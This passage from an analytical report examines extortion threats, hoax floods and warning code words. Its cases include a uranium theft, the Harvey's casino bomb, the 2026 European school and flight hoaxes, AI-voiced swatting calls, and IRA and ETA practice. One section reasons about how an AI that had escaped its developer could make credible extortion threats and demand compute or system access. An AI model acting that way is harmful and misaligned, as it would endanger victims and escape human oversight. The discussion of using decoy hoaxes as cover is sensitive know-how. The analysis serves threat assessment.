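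The vial and the company's own records both made the threat believable. Hendry (1980) reports in *Safeguards System Response in an Actual Uranium Diversion Incident* that the plant had noticed two missing containers and started an investigation before the letter came. Hendry worked for General Electric, which had an interest in showing that its controls worked, but the missing containers would have confirmed the sender's claim in any case. It was also easy to believe that the sender would follow through, since posting a few vials takes little effort.

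The same evidence helped to catch him, because few people could have taken uranium from inside the plant. NEST's scientists and a psycholinguist who studied the letter for the FBI correctly concluded that the writer had no technical training and probably worked at the plant. On February 1, the day of the deadline, the FBI arrested a temporary employee of one of the plant's subcontractors, and he led them to the uranium in a nearby field. According to the Los Angeles Times, this was the only known extortion case up to 1986 that involved radioactive material.

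On August 26, 1980, men pretending to deliver a copying machine left a very large conventional bomb in a metal box at Harvey's casino, near Lake Tahoe in Nevada, with a note demanding $3 million. Bomb technicians soon saw that it was the most complex homemade bomb yet found in the United States, so nobody could doubt the extortionist's capability. His resolve hardly mattered by then, because the bomb was in place and, according to the note, even its maker could not disarm it. This is close to Schelling's idea of leaving the victim with the last chance to prevent the harm.

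It was much less clear what the casino would get for its money. The note promised instructions for moving the bomb safely, but no one could check them without trying them. Tahoe Quarterly's *The Man Behind the Bomb* recounts that the FBI persuaded the casino's owner to arrange a fake payment, hoping to delay the explosion and catch the extortionist, but the handover failed. After studying the bomb for more than 30 hours, the technicians tried to disable it by remote control. It exploded and destroyed much of the building, but the area had been cleared and nobody was hurt. According to *How to Catch a Criminal*, a tip later connected the bomb to a gambler who had lost heavily at the casino.

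Both extortionists proved that they had something, and neither was paid.

### The cost of proof

Evidence that convinces a victim also reveals something about the attack. In Wilmington, it pointed to the people who could have carried out the theft. At Harvey's, it showed responders where the bomb was, which gave them time to empty the building and a chance to disarm the bomb, though they failed. An extortionist who hides a bomb and reveals nothing keeps the advantage of surprise but looks much like the hundreds of hoaxers.

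Proof can therefore raise c and lower D at the same time. The victim in the second row of the first table thinks there is a 10% chance that the sender can attack. Paying would reduce its expected loss by 500, less than the demand of 1,000. If proof raised c to 90% but also allowed an evacuation that cut the possible harm from 10,000 to 1,000, paying would reduce the expected loss by only 450, and the extortion would be slightly less likely to succeed. If the evacuation only halved the harm, the reduction would be 2,250 and the victim should pay.

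How much an extortionist risks by proving a threat depends on the kind of harm. A thief who has copied a company's files can publish a sample and still hold the rest, and the company cannot take them back. The main risk is that the sample shows how little the files matter, as it did for the ransomware victim in the previous section. Someone who plans to exploit a flaw in a computer system risks more, because the victim may repair the flaw after seeing it demonstrated. Extortion therefore works best when the harm is still possible after the victim knows about it, which is usually not true of a surprise attack.

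Decoys add to the disadvantages of giving proof, because proof attached to the one real threat among 200 would show responders where to search, as a code word would.

Collecting the money can also expose the sender. In 1975 an extortionist threatened to detonate a nuclear bomb in New York unless paid $30 million, and enclosed a drawing good enough to worry NEST's scientists. The FBI left a fake ransom at the agreed place, but nobody came for it and the sender never wrote again.

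### What changes when the sender is an AI

An AI that had escaped its developer would start with no record of carrying out threats or keeping promises. Schelling points out that reputation depends on continuity between one dealing and the next. The AI could try to build a reputation by carrying out small threats and honouring small bargains, but each episode would give investigators more evidence and more time.

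An autonomous AI would also have no body to arrest. The police ended the Orlando threat by arresting one boy, and fear of arrest is one reason a human extortionist might not carry out an attack. An AI could still lose the computers it runs on, but if it seems to have less to fear from attacking, victims may find it easier to believe that it would attack. They would have less reason to trust its promise not to attack if they give in, because it is hard to see what penalty an AI would accept for breaking its word when nobody can sue or imprison it.

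If several copies of the AI are running, shutting one down may not prevent the attack, which makes refusing more dangerous. But the copy that negotiates may not control the others, so a victim could pay one and then face an attack or a second demand from another. States face a similar problem when they coerce a country that other states can also punish. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* recommends that they show they can control those other states. An AI would struggle to show that it controls its copies to a victim who doesn't know how many exist. A digital signature would prove where a message came from, but not that every copy would respect the deal.

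An AI might be able to make a more credible promise than a person, because its program could be written to stand down after payment. A victim who could read the program would have stronger evidence than a criminal's word. However, the victim would also need to know that this program was actually in control and that the AI could not rewrite it. Both seem hard to establish about a system that has already escaped the people who built it.

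The victim's decision also depends heavily on what the AI demands. Paying money may end the extortion, but handing over computing power or access to other systems could make the AI more capable of carrying out its next threat. A victim asked for these has to take later demands into account.

People do pay ransomware gangs, even though no court would enforce the gangs' promises. They are especially likely to pay if the ransom is fairly small, they urgently need their data or they are insured. But an AI could easily be more frightening than a human extortionist and still collect less. Suppose a victim gives it the same 50% chance of being able to attack as in the first row of the table, but raises w from 60% to 90% and b from 10% to 80%. The threat's credibility rises from 30% to 45%, while c(w − b) falls from 25% to 5%. The victim should now refuse to pay, but responders have more reason to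 search.

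## Do floods of false threats make people ignore a real one?

After several false alarms, people may take the next one less seriously. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and a decoy meant to make people dismiss a real threat depends on it. But hoaxes can also delay responders who still believe every threat, or make people more alert. Disbelief and delay help an attacker while alertness hurts, so whether a flood of false threats is useful to the attacker depends on which effects are strongest.

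### The European hoaxes of 2026

In the first week of November 2026, anonymous emails claimed there were bombs on dozens of European flights. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic, recorded seven threatened flights on Tuesday and 14 on Thursday, and the European Union's transport commissioner reported 11 more on Friday, according to Adevărul's *Când un e-mail pune Europa în alertă*. Reuters counted at least 27 affected flights on Thursday because it included planes with a military escort. Even by that count, the hoaxes affected only about one in a thousand flights over Europe that day.

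Nobody found a bomb, but in The Korea Times' *More than dozen flights in Europe receive bomb threats*, the aviation security specialist Philip Baum estimates that a single disruption could cost an airline as much as $250,000. Czech police searched four planes in Prague even though they did not find the threats credible. "Credible" in a police statement is usually a yes-or-no judgement, but even a very unlikely threat can justify searching an airliner full of people.

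Schools received far more threats. Waves of them reached Italian schools on October 19 and November 2, and the largest followed on November 11, according to CBS News' *Schools in Italy, U.K. and Ireland get hoax bomb threats*. That morning the same email reached about 6,300 of Italy's 7,476 state schools, which occupy some 40,000 sites, according to Il Tempo's *Allarmi bomba a oltre 6mila scuole*.

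The number of schools that evacuated is less certain. The education minister, Giuseppe Valditara, gave an early figure of 300. Isola (2026), in *Allarme bomba via mail in centinaia di scuole*, reports this as the number of schools that had received the email so far, but Republic World's *'Genocide Against Italians'* reports it as the number that had evacuated. Two days later, Il Tempo's *Allarmi bomba, il Viminale stabilisce la linea* reported that more than 300 schools had evacuated on November 11 and about 70 the next day. If that is right, about 5% of the schools that received the email evacuated.

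Irish police called a similar message on the same day "not credible" and did not advise any school to evacuate. Police in Scotland also treated the emails as hoaxes. The Associated Press knew of no evacuations in Ireland or the United Kingdom. However, LaPresse's *Allarmi bomba in oltre 6mila scuole, giovedì istituti aperti* (2026) cited British media reports that schools in Northern Ireland had sent pupils home.

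Part of the difference may come from who made the decision. In Italy, many head teachers had to decide for themselves how to respond to an alarming email, and some may not have known at first how many other schools had received it. The Irish police could see the whole pattern and gave everyone the same advice.

Valditara also drew on that pattern when he told the television channel La7 that the large number of schools "demonstrates how little credibility the threat has", according to a Republic World report based on Reuters. The reasoning is sound for any one school. The 6,300 schools that received the email have roughly 34,000 sites. If there had been a bomb at one of those sites, the chance of its being at any particular one would have been about 0.003%, below the 0.01% response threshold in the earlier worked example.

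A low risk at the average school doesn't mean that every school in the country is safe. Sending the email to more schools doesn't reduce the chance that one of them contains a bomb, and it makes that school harder to identify. A sender who wanted to hide a real attack would want officials to assume that all the schools are safe because the average one is.

### Italy's new rule

On November 13, Interior Minister Matteo Piantedosi told prefects and police chiefs to treat a threat as unreliable if it is plainly serial, meaning that one source has sent identical or very similar messages to many recipients. Under the exceptions listed in Open's *Allarmi bomba, la direttiva di Piantedosi ai prefetti* (2026), officials should still increase protection, and evacuate if necessary, when someone finds a suspicious object, cameras pick up something that could be connected to the threat, or there is information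 about a risk to that particular site. Schools in several cities later received another email, whose sender complained that the demands had been ignored. No school had evacuated when Il Giornale reported the email in *Nuova mail di minacce alle scuole italiane. Ma nessuna evacuazione*.

Within about a month, Italy went from hundreds of evacuations to none. This was mostly a decision by officials, though it resembles the cry-wolf effect. They concluded that this kind of message carries almost no information and told schools to stop acting on it, but kept paying attention to physical evidence.

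That distinction matters for decoys because a school that ignores the email but still reports a strange package is about as safe as if the email had never come. But under the rule, a true warning that looked like part of a series would not lead to an evacuation by itself.

The rule also has an exception for sites with "previous episodes". Many schools had by then received more than one threat, so a cautious official could apply it to many of them. CityNow's *Falsi allarmi bomba nelle scuole* (2026) quotes another part of the directive, which asks officials to be careful about public statements because uncontrolled news of the alarms can amplify their effects.

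Before the rule, the hoaxes had tied up a lot of people. In Rome alone, more than 100 local police patrols responded to the alarms of November 11, and traffic around the schools came to a standstill. *Allarme bomba nelle scuole*, on the news republishing site HeadTopics, describes a Roman head teacher waiting 20 minutes on the emergency line. The police reached her school at 2 p.m., about four hours after the emails went out, and made only a visual check. If that account is accurate, people in Rome with other emergencies may also have had to wait.

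The same article mentions a 16-year-old near Venice who did not really believe the threat because nothing had come of the alarms on previous days. He still left the building with everyone else when the head teacher came into the classroom. One pupil is weak evidence, but his case suggests that people can stop believing in a threat and still respond to it, especially when someone else makes the decision.

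### Who sent the emails?

As of mid-November, no government had publicly said who sent the emails. Many were signed "Mikhail Andropov", but the organisation they claimed to come from varied by country, and Proto Thema's *Στα ίχνη του «Μιχαήλ Αντρόποφ»* notes that nobody has shown that all the threats came from one source. The founder of Male State, a Russian misogynist movement whose name appeared on one message, denied involvement.

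It can take a long time to find out who sent hoax threats. In September 2026, Ukrainian authorities arrested a man suspected of sending bomb threats to thousands of schools, shopping centres and other institutions since 2024, as ANP's *Verdachte aangehouden na doorbraak bommeldingen sinds 2024* reports. Investigators had identified him more than a year earlier, but he had fled to Belarus. Czech intelligence believes that somebody in Russia probably paid him, according to iDNES.cz's *Na Ukrajině zatkli podezřelého z bombových výhrůžek českým školám*. He was arrested before the hoaxes of October and November, so he probably did not send those.

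A large wave of false threats can occur without a state behind it. India had almost a thousand false threats against aircraft in 2024, about ten times as many as the year before, and the people police arrested included a 17-year-old.

None of these reports establishes that the sender of the European emails used AI, and sending one message to thousands of addresses hardly requires it. The wave therefore provides evidence about how institutions respond to a flood of threats, but almost none about what AI adds.

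### AI-voiced hoax calls

Evidence of AI use is better in the United States, where hoaxers have begun making calls with synthetic voices. These calls are a form of swatting, which means reporting a false emergency to bring a large police response to a victim's door. In August 2026, a caller using an AI-generated voice made a bomb threat to a high school in Yuba County, California. Police responded overnight and the school cancelled classes, but there was no bomb.

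About 14% of dispatchers in a survey said that hoaxers had targeted them with AI tools, according to KBIA's *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers*, an NPR report. APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff, and the Public Safety Threat Alliance, a cybersecurity group, organised the survey, which drew 766 responses between December 2025 and January 2026.

The text of the original study, the Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026), does not include the 14% figure. It counts 262 instances of dispatchers encountering AI-generated voices. If each instance came from a different respondent, that would be 34% of respondents. The 14% might be a share of all the tactics respondents reported, rather than of the respondents, but neither source explains it.

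Both numbers are also rough for other reasons. APCO sent the survey to its members and industry contacts, and those who had dealt with swatting were probably more likely to answer. The study often counts each response as a separate call centre, although two colleagues could have described the same one. Dispatchers also had to judge by ear whether a voice was synthetic, so they would have missed the most convincing fakes and may have mistaken some human callers for machines.

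In the survey, 641 of the 766 respondents reported at least one swatting incident in the past year, and 68 reported more than ten. Another 60 could not say, partly because their systems were too old to keep track.

Hoax calls have not so far made American dispatchers stop responding. April Heinze of NENA, another association for emergency call staff, told NPR that dispatchers will send help even when a call shows signs of being a hoax, because they cannot take chances when lives may be at stake. If they already respond to nearly every such call, a more realistic voice can do little to increase the first response. It may do more harm later, by delaying the discovery that nothing has happened. AI could also let one person make many more calls, which would add to overload.

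American call centres would struggle to notice a flood of that kind. Over a third of respondents (277) said no central authority or outside agency tracks swatting in their area. If one person called five neighbouring counties, the call centres might not connect the calls until police had already gone out. Italian officials could recognise a series of threats because the emails were the same and thousands of schools answer to one ministry.

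The study also describes a call in March 2026 in which an AI-generated voice demanded $10,000 from a police dispatch centre and threatened to detonate a bomb. This was an extortion threat, but it was made to responders, who were well placed to investigate it but not to pay.

### How British police sorted thousands of threats

Unlike the recent hoaxes, the false threats against Britain's railways in the 1990s came alongside real bombs. Jenkins and Gersten (2001), in *Protecting Public Surface Transportation Against Terrorism and Serious Crime*, count 41 IRA attacks on transport in England between 1991 and 1997, with 81 devices, 29 explosions and three deaths. There were 6,569 telephoned bomb threats in the same period. The British Transport Police dealt with 1,683 hoax calls in 1991 alone.

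The police could not close a station for every call. They studied every attack and hoax to learn how the two differed, and judged each new threat against that record and the general level of danger at the time. They took every threat seriously at first. If one looked like a hoax, they downgraded it, but they did not dismiss it until the deadline had passed. Even when a threat was serious, they did not usually evacuate unless a search found a suspicious object, because people leaving a station might walk towards the bomb.

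The police considered about 100 of the threats, or fewer than 2%, serious. They ordered a full or partial evacuation in 41 cases, or 0.6% of the total, which is about an eighth of the evacuation rate in Italian schools on November 11.

These figures show that a police force can receive many false threats for years without closing every threatened place or ignoring every threat. As the police became familiar with the IRA's methods, searches took less time and disruptions grew shorter.

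The figures don't show how many real bombs the police missed. The numbers of attacks and evacuations were both 41 by coincidence, and Jenkins and Gersten don't say how many of the attacks followed a telephone call, or whether any of those calls were among the 98% that seemed less serious. If every attack had followed exactly one call, about one call in 160 would have been genuine. The police could then have dismissed every call and been right more than 99% of the time, so a high rate of correct dismissals wouldn't show that they sorted the calls well. To judge the system, we would need to know how the police responded to each genuine call.

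The low death toll is only weak evidence that sorting worked. Jenkins and Gersten partly credit the police, but half of the IRA's devices also failed to work as intended, and the IRA seldom tried to kill large numbers of people.

### The cry-wolf effect

Some of the best evidence on whether false alarms lead to deaths comes from tornadoes. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, but the proportion varies by area. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used this variation to show that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for other differences such as storm strength. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by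 14% to 32%.

That is a large effect, but the researchers could not observe what anyone did when the warning came. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which people received advice on whether to treat a town's roads against ice, then made the decision themselves over many simulated nights. Treatment cost money, but leaving the roads untreated on a freezing night incurred a large penalty. When the advice had produced many false alarms, people followed it less often and made worse decisions. Slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference, while telling people the probability of freezing helped more.

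Surveys of people in tornado-prone areas are less consistent. Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, even though their impressions of the false-alarm rate had little relation to the actual rate. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the southeastern United States and found no such link. Respondents who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they would protect themselves.

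The cry-wolf effect is therefore probably real but moderate, at least for weather. It is hard to say how far this applies to bomb threats. About one tornado warning in four comes true, but at most about one in 160 of the railway threats did, and none of the Italian emails was genuine. Disbelief could be much stronger at such rates than in any of these studies. People may also forgive a forecaster's honest mistake more easily than they would keep obeying a hoaxer. On the other hand, a dispatcher has a procedure to follow, unlike a family deciding whether to go down to the basement.

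### Searching for something that is almost never there

Responders who do search may still overlook a bomb because they do not expect to find one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for a target in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later work found that newly trained airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

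Haste seems to be part of the problem. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that people who repeatedly see nothing begin to answer "no" almost automatically, and found that the effect disappeared when volunteers could correct their last answer. Other researchers then found that people searching more difficult images kept missing rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

In real searches, targets can be far rarer than 1%. During the IRA's campaign, passengers on the London Underground and the railways left behind more than 250,000 items a year. Staff had to check every unattended bag, and according to Jenkins and Gersten, none was ever found to be connected with a bomb. The authorities regularly left suspicious bags on trains and in stations to see whether staff would find them. This sort of practice has some laboratory support. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short sessions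 with frequent targets and immediate feedback reduced misses afterwards.

If bomb searchers missed as many targets as those volunteers did, the 5% chance of finding the real attack in the earlier overload example would fall to 3.5%. This is only an illustration, because searching a building with dogs and colleagues is very different from searching pictures on a screen. But it suggests that a flood could make each search worse even if the searchers follow every instruction.

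### When a real attack comes among the hoaxes

Of these cases, the bombing of Victoria Station in London on February 18, 1991 comes closest to an attack that responders missed because of hoaxes. A bomb had exploded at Paddington Station about three hours earlier, and about 20 hoax calls followed. Hamill notes in *The Code Word Conundrum in the Northern Ireland Conflict* that the genuine warning about Victoria arrived among them. The station stayed open, and the explosion killed one person.

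According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bombs Rip Rail Stations in London*, police sources considered the warning too vague and too late to close every station during the morning rush. It came 40 minutes before the explosion and claimed that there would be bombs at all of London's main-line stations. The hoaxes may also have made the warning harder to take seriously, but it would have been difficult to act on even without them.

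For the same reason, it would be hard to identify cases where hoaxes did cause responders to miss an attack. Investigators can find out that a warning came in and nobody acted on it, but it is much harder to tell what responders would have done without the earlier false calls. A lack of clear examples should therefore not be very reassuring.

The authorities' behaviour after the Victoria bombing is easier to interpret. They closed all of London's main-line stations, the first time they had done so because of a threat. Over the following week, British Rail and the Underground received 85 more bomb threats. Later, the IRA closed 40 stations with false warnings. The Independent's *IRA bomb alert brings travel chaos in London* reports that the authorities felt they had to search them all because four small devices had gone off in the city a few days before.

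The effect of a hoax seems to depend heavily on recent events. After weeks of empty threats, Italian officials told schools to disregard the next one. After real bombs in London, the authorities responded to vague calls they might otherwise have discounted. An attacker who spent weeks building disbelief could probably use it only once, because the first real attack would make people take the remaining hoaxes seriously again. Those hoaxes would be more useful for causing overload, and any extortion threat that came with them would be easier to believe.

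## How have armed groups combined true warnings with hoaxes?

The Provisional IRA and ETA, a group that fought for a Basque state independent of Spain and France, both needed people to believe their warnings, and both had reasons to lie. They planted bombs in public places and telephoned beforehand, partly because they lost support when civilians died. If the police ignored the call, people died anyway. But a false call could empty a railway station as well as a true one, and it took almost no effort. The IRA made many false calls, while a former leader of ETA says that his group never did.

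### The IRA's hoaxes

Some IRA hoaxes accompanied a real bomb. A former member told Brown that planting one bomb and giving three extra warnings would "treble the effect" of the bomb, by disrupting traffic and business in other places too. Other hoaxes had little or nothing behind them. Members called this tactic "the 10p", after the price of a call from a public telephone. The largest hoaxes disrupted transport and sport in England:

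| Date | What the callers threatened | What happened | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 1991 | London's main-line stations | Police shut the whole London commuter network, stranding 1,000 trains and 450,000 passengers | £50 million |
| March 26 and April 3, 1997 | Main roads in England | Heavy disruption, but no injuries | £80 million |
| April 1997 | The Grand National, a famous horse race | The organisers evacuated 70,000 people and postponed the race | Part of an estimated £250 million for three scares that month |
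| April 18–21, 1997 | Airports, the M6 motorway, railways and Trafalgar Square | Much of England's main transport infrastructure closed | No separate estimate |

The costs are rough, and the £80 million and the £250 million, a press estimate that Hamill cites, may partly overlap.

Few of these scares consisted only of hoaxes. A small bomb exploded near one station on December 17, 1991. *Codewords that prove terrorists are the real thing* (Sengupta, 1997) mentions real bombs in the town of Wilmslow in the same week as the first road hoaxes. Brown describes the calls of April 18–21 as bloodless hoaxes, but a newspaper headline in Hamill's references mentions two small bombs on the first day. A few small explosions probably did a lot to keep the hoaxes believable.

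The organisers held the Grand National two days late. Callers gave another coded warning, but this time the police and the organisers went ahead, with the prime minister among the spectators. The second threat was also a hoax. Hamill gives no reason for the decision, but the police had had two days to search and guard the course, so they may have had good evidence that there was no bomb. That would not mean they had stopped believing the IRA in general. Airports were still closing in response to the group's calls later that month.

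### One code word, 61 calls

IRA callers often gave a code word to show that they spoke for the group. In 1992 George Churchill-Coleman, the head of Scotland Yard's anti-terrorist branch, said that callers had used one such word 61 times, according to a newspaper report that Hamill cites. Bombs exploded after 22 of those calls, experts made bombs safe after 2, and the other 37 calls were hoaxes.

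Most calls that used the code word were false, but about 39% were true. At most about one in 160 telephoned threats to Britain's railways was genuine, which suggests that the code word made a call at least 60 times as credible, although the two figures cover different periods and targets.

The police could have reason to act on a code word even if the group using it often lied. With a response threshold of 1%, as in one of the earlier examples, the group could make 99 false calls for every true one before the police would do better to ignore the code word.

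The more a response costs, the more likely or harmful a threat must be to justify it. At a credibility of 39%, a shutdown that costs £50 million is worthwhile only if it would prevent nearly £130 million of harm when the threat is real. A group that tries to make each hoax as costly as possible therefore gives the government a better reason to stop responding. By April 1997 some people doubted that shutdowns were worth it. Hamill cites a *Guardian* article from that month in which Richard Clutterbuck suggested that it might be time to let the public take its chances. The transport secretary preferred to investigate every threat.

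The count covers only one code word and doesn't record what the police did after each call. The police classed the 37 hoaxes as false messages from genuine IRA callers, but somebody outside the group may have learned the word and made some of them. In Hamill's own collection of press reports, by contrast, 58% of the IRA code words came with warnings of real bombs and only 14% with hoaxes. But newspapers are more likely to report an explosion than a false alarm, so the press figures probably understate the hoaxes. John O'Hagan, a former IRA member, told Brown that the group did not use hoaxes regularly. That is hard to reconcile with 37 false calls out of 61, unless the word was in use during an unusually busy period.

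### ETA and the Hipercor bombing

Antton Etxebeste, once ETA's second-in-command, told Brown that the group "never lies" and that false warnings "would have discredited us". ETA did give misleading warnings to draw police into danger, but Etxebeste claimed only that it never telephoned a threat without a real attack behind it. Counterterrorism experts from the Guardia Civil, a Spanish police force that fought ETA for decades, confirmed his claim to Brown. Their support is valuable because they had no obvious reason to flatter the group, but Brown neither names nor quotes them.

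Etxebeste's explanation draws partly on an attack in which the police disbelieved a true warning. On June 19, 1987, ETA left a car bomb in the car park under the Hipercor store in Barcelona. Barcelona City Council's *The Hurt of Hipercor* (2017) quotes the court judgments that followed. Just before 3 p.m., an ETA member telephoned the police, the store and the newspaper *Avui* to say that a bomb would explode between 3:30 and 3:40. Police arrived at 3:28. The store's own guards searched without dogs or detection equipment, and nobody evacuated the building, although the fire brigade thought this would take only ten minutes. When the stated time passed without an explosion, the police decided the warning was a false alarm, and one of the two officers returned to normal duty. The bomb exploded at 4:08 and killed 21 people.

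Other accounts differ. Brown writes that police cleared the building once and then let shoppers back in. According to a same-day report in the Los Angeles Times (1987), *Avui* received its warning only five minutes before the explosion. The judgments are probably the most reliable source, since the courts had years to examine the evidence.

The courts blamed the police for doing nothing, and some victims won compensation from the state. But ETA's mistake about the time also helped make a true warning look false. British railway police kept a threat open until its deadline had passed. Even under that rule, police could have dismissed ETA's warning almost half an hour too early.

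The deaths provoked a backlash against ETA. Hundreds of thousands of people marched in Barcelona (Brown says 750,000, the city council between 300,000 and 500,000), and radical Basque nationalists criticised the group for the first time. Etxebeste accused the police of having "set a trap for us". The judgments don't support this. They describe officers who deferred to the store's business interests. Whatever the reason for the police's inaction, ETA had learned how badly it could be harmed when a true warning was ignored. According to Etxebeste, the group then tried in several ways to leave the police no excuse for disbelief, including by avoiding pure hoaxes.

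Brown argues that ETA could have caused as much disruption with hoaxes as the IRA did, and that the main difference was how much each group stood to lose by lying. That is plausible but hard to test with two groups, especially since much of the evidence about what they stood to lose comes from their own actions and statements. Other differences could matter too. By 1997, for example, the IRA had a particular reason to prefer hoaxes to bombs, because killings might have set back peace negotiations.

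Two incidents also cast some doubt on ETA's claim. In December 2004 a caller using ETA's name told the Basque newspaper *Gara* that a bomb would explode at Real Madrid's stadium. Rediff's *Real match abandoned after bomb threat* (2004) reports that close to 70,000 people left mid-match and the police found nothing. The police had called the threat "credible", according to Mail & Guardian's *Eta bomb scare clears Madrid stadium* (2004), and ETA had set off five small bombs in Madrid just over a week earlier. Heckle's *Hoax Closes Airport for Evacuation, Search* describes the evacuation of Ibiza airport after *Gara* passed on another warning, which also appears to have been false.

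None of these reports establishes who called. If it was ETA, the group did sometimes make hoax threats. If it was somebody else, they used ETA's name and the newspaper it usually used for warnings to empty a stadium, which is easier when the group being imitated has a reputation for telling the truth.

### How the groups set their calls apart from pranks

In 1971 the head of the Royal Ulster Constabulary (RUC), Northern Ireland's police force, complained of about 20 bomb hoaxes a day in Belfast alone. To distinguish their own calls from pranks like these, the IRA and ETA used code words, intermediaries and repeated calls.

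The IRA's leadership chose a code word and gave it to senior members and to the newsrooms and other organisations that took the group's calls. Those who received a call needed some evidence that the word came from the IRA. According to the Los Angeles Times' *IRA Code Words Spell Real Threat*, people came to accept a word as authentic if callers had used it in earlier warnings that proved true. Hamill adds that a known member of the group can also vouch for a word. Before the IRA bombed Canary Wharf in London in 1996, the caller rang a journalist who recognised his voice.

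The earliest code word that Hamill found came with a different kind of proof. In 1966 the Ulster Volunteer Force, a Protestant armed group, announced that it had murdered a man who the police believed had died in a drunken fall. The police exhumed the body and found a gunshot wound. Nobody had to trust the group, because it had revealed something that outsiders did not know. A new group therefore gets little benefit from a code word until it has confirmed the word with a real act.

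The IRA often phoned its warnings to a news organisation or the Samaritans, a charity that runs a telephone helpline, and relied on them to tell the police. ETA used radio stations, newspapers and the Red Cross. If the police then failed to act, an independent witness could say when the warning came and what it contained. A witness lowers the response threshold by making a threat more embarrassing to ignore, but doesn't raise the threat's credibility as a code word does.

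Calling several organisations made a warning somewhat more credible, because a drunk or a bored student was less likely to go to that trouble and several witnesses are harder to ignore than one. Repeated calls also gave some protection against a misheard message. Etxebeste told Brown that ETA adopted intermediaries because of Hipercor, but the group had already telephoned a newspaper as well as the store on the day of that bombing, so the practice was not entirely new.

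All these methods help to show who is calling, but not whether the caller is telling the truth or has the details right. In 1998 a splinter group, the Real IRA, telephoned warnings before it bombed Omagh in Northern Ireland. The callers seem to have given the wrong location, and police acting on the warnings may have moved people closer to the bomb, which killed 29 people.

A code word can also make lying more worthwhile. In the earlier example based on Brown's model, the group hoaxes only while the chance of a prank is below 15%, so a code word that cut this chance from 20% to 1% would make hoaxing worthwhile again. Brown counts the restraint of the IRA and ETA as evidence that frequent pranks keep armed groups truthful. But the IRA fits this claim poorly, because it operated amid a great many pranks and most of the 61 calls it made with that one code word still seem to have been hoaxes.

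### Did the police use code words to sort calls?

People in a position to know disagree about how the system worked. Sengupta reported that the IRA and the security forces agreed on each new word, which then passed from the Irish police to the RUC's intelligence department, Special Branch, and on to forces in Britain. Specialists told the Los Angeles Times that the IRA chose the words itself. Police officers Hamill interviewed denied agreeing any words with the group, and one said no master list existed.

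Accounts of how the police used code words also conflict. A retired RUC chief superintendent told Brown that a code word made no difference to the response. Another retired officer said the police went to every call but assumed the IRA was behind any call with a recognised word. A Special Branch veteran said a quick search might be enough if a call had no code word, sounded unconvincing and matched no intelligence. Hamill's interviewees insisted that they took every warning equally seriously, then acknowledged that a code word increased their "sense of urgency".

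These accounts are fairly consistent if the police nearly always went to the scene but used the code word to help decide how long to search. Rank may explain some of the disagreement about lists, since an officer at a local station might never have seen the code words that Special Branch handled. Practice probably also varied by place, since the British Transport Police needed some way to sort their calls.

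Code words were also an unreliable filter because people invented and copied them. Peter Gurney, an army bomb disposal officer who worked in London in the 1970s, recalled that the Metropolitan Police sometimes received 200 hoax calls a day, at least 50 of them with supposed code words. The callers had read that the IRA used code words, so they made up their own, and the police could not tell which were real. Genuine code words also leaked. One newspaper printed the word the IRA had used to warn of a bomb at Heathrow airport, and a police investigation found London Underground employees encouraging others to make threats using code words from calls to their office.

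People who took warning calls often couldn't check the code words. Telephonists at the *Birmingham Mail* logged 401 threatening calls between 1971 and 1992 without knowing any code words. The television station that received a warning half an hour before the Omagh bombing had no list of them.

The IRA took great trouble to maintain its code words, even though ordinary police officers made little use of them. Special Branch veterans told Brown that the words' main purpose was diplomatic. A code word could show the British government that an envoy really spoke for the IRA's leadership. Attaching the word to warnings also showed that the leadership had authorised the attacks and could therefore stop them if the two sides reached a deal. That would make the code word part of an offer to negotiate, as well as a way of getting a building evacuated.

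### How far to trust the interviews

Much of this rests on what people told Brown years after the events. Brown's sources on the IRA included eight former members, six former police or army officers and seven journalists, but Etxebeste was the only former ETA leader among the sources. A support group for republican ex-prisoners arranged access to several of the former IRA members, so they may not be typical. Seven of the eight compared the IRA to fish that depend on the sea around them, an image from Mao Zedong's writing on guerrilla war. They may have learned to think about public support this way as members, or they may have been giving Brown a well-practised official account.

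Former IRA members have an interest in describing a disciplined organisation that tried to spare civilians, and the police have an interest in saying that they never neglected a warning. Each group is more believable when it admits something unflattering. The former members gain little by describing hoaxes and ambushes, and press reports confirm that the large hoaxes happened. However, several former members also believed that the authorities had deliberately let bombs kill people, and none could name an occasion.

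Etxebeste's claim that ETA never lied is weaker evidence than the IRA's admissions because it flatters his own side. He also may not have known whether it was true. Spain had him exiled and imprisoned after peace talks broke down, and he lost his leadership role some time in the 1990s, so he could easily be right about the 1980s without knowing who telephoned *Gara* in 2004.

### Hoaxes as cover for a real attack

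Nearly all these hoaxes worked only if the police believed them. They were credible because of real bombs and true warnings, and the IRA would have gained nothing by teaching the police to ignore its calls.

Mahoney describes a similar pattern in Peru, where the Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement often used both warnings and hoaxes, while the more brutal Shining Path had little use for either. Two groups are not much evidence, but it makes sense that the two would go together, since a group that never warns has no true warnings for its hoaxes to imitate.

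Extortionists can borrow credibility in the same way. In 2007 a criminal gang that falsely claimed to be the IRA extorted £820,000 from a partner in a London law firm. According to Hamill, the gang's Irish accents and death threats were enough to convince him. Because the IRA had killed people for decades, the gang didn't need to prove that it could kill.

Examples of planned decoys are much harder to find. Hamill, citing a book by Kieran McEvoy, describes an IRA plan to break out of Crumlin Road Prison in Belfast while a series of real and hoax bomb threats elsewhere in the city distracted the security forces. The IRA aborted the attempt, so it shows that an armed group thought of using overload as cover, but not whether it would have worked. The plan also depended on the police believing the threats, since threats they ignored would not have drawn anyone away from the prison.

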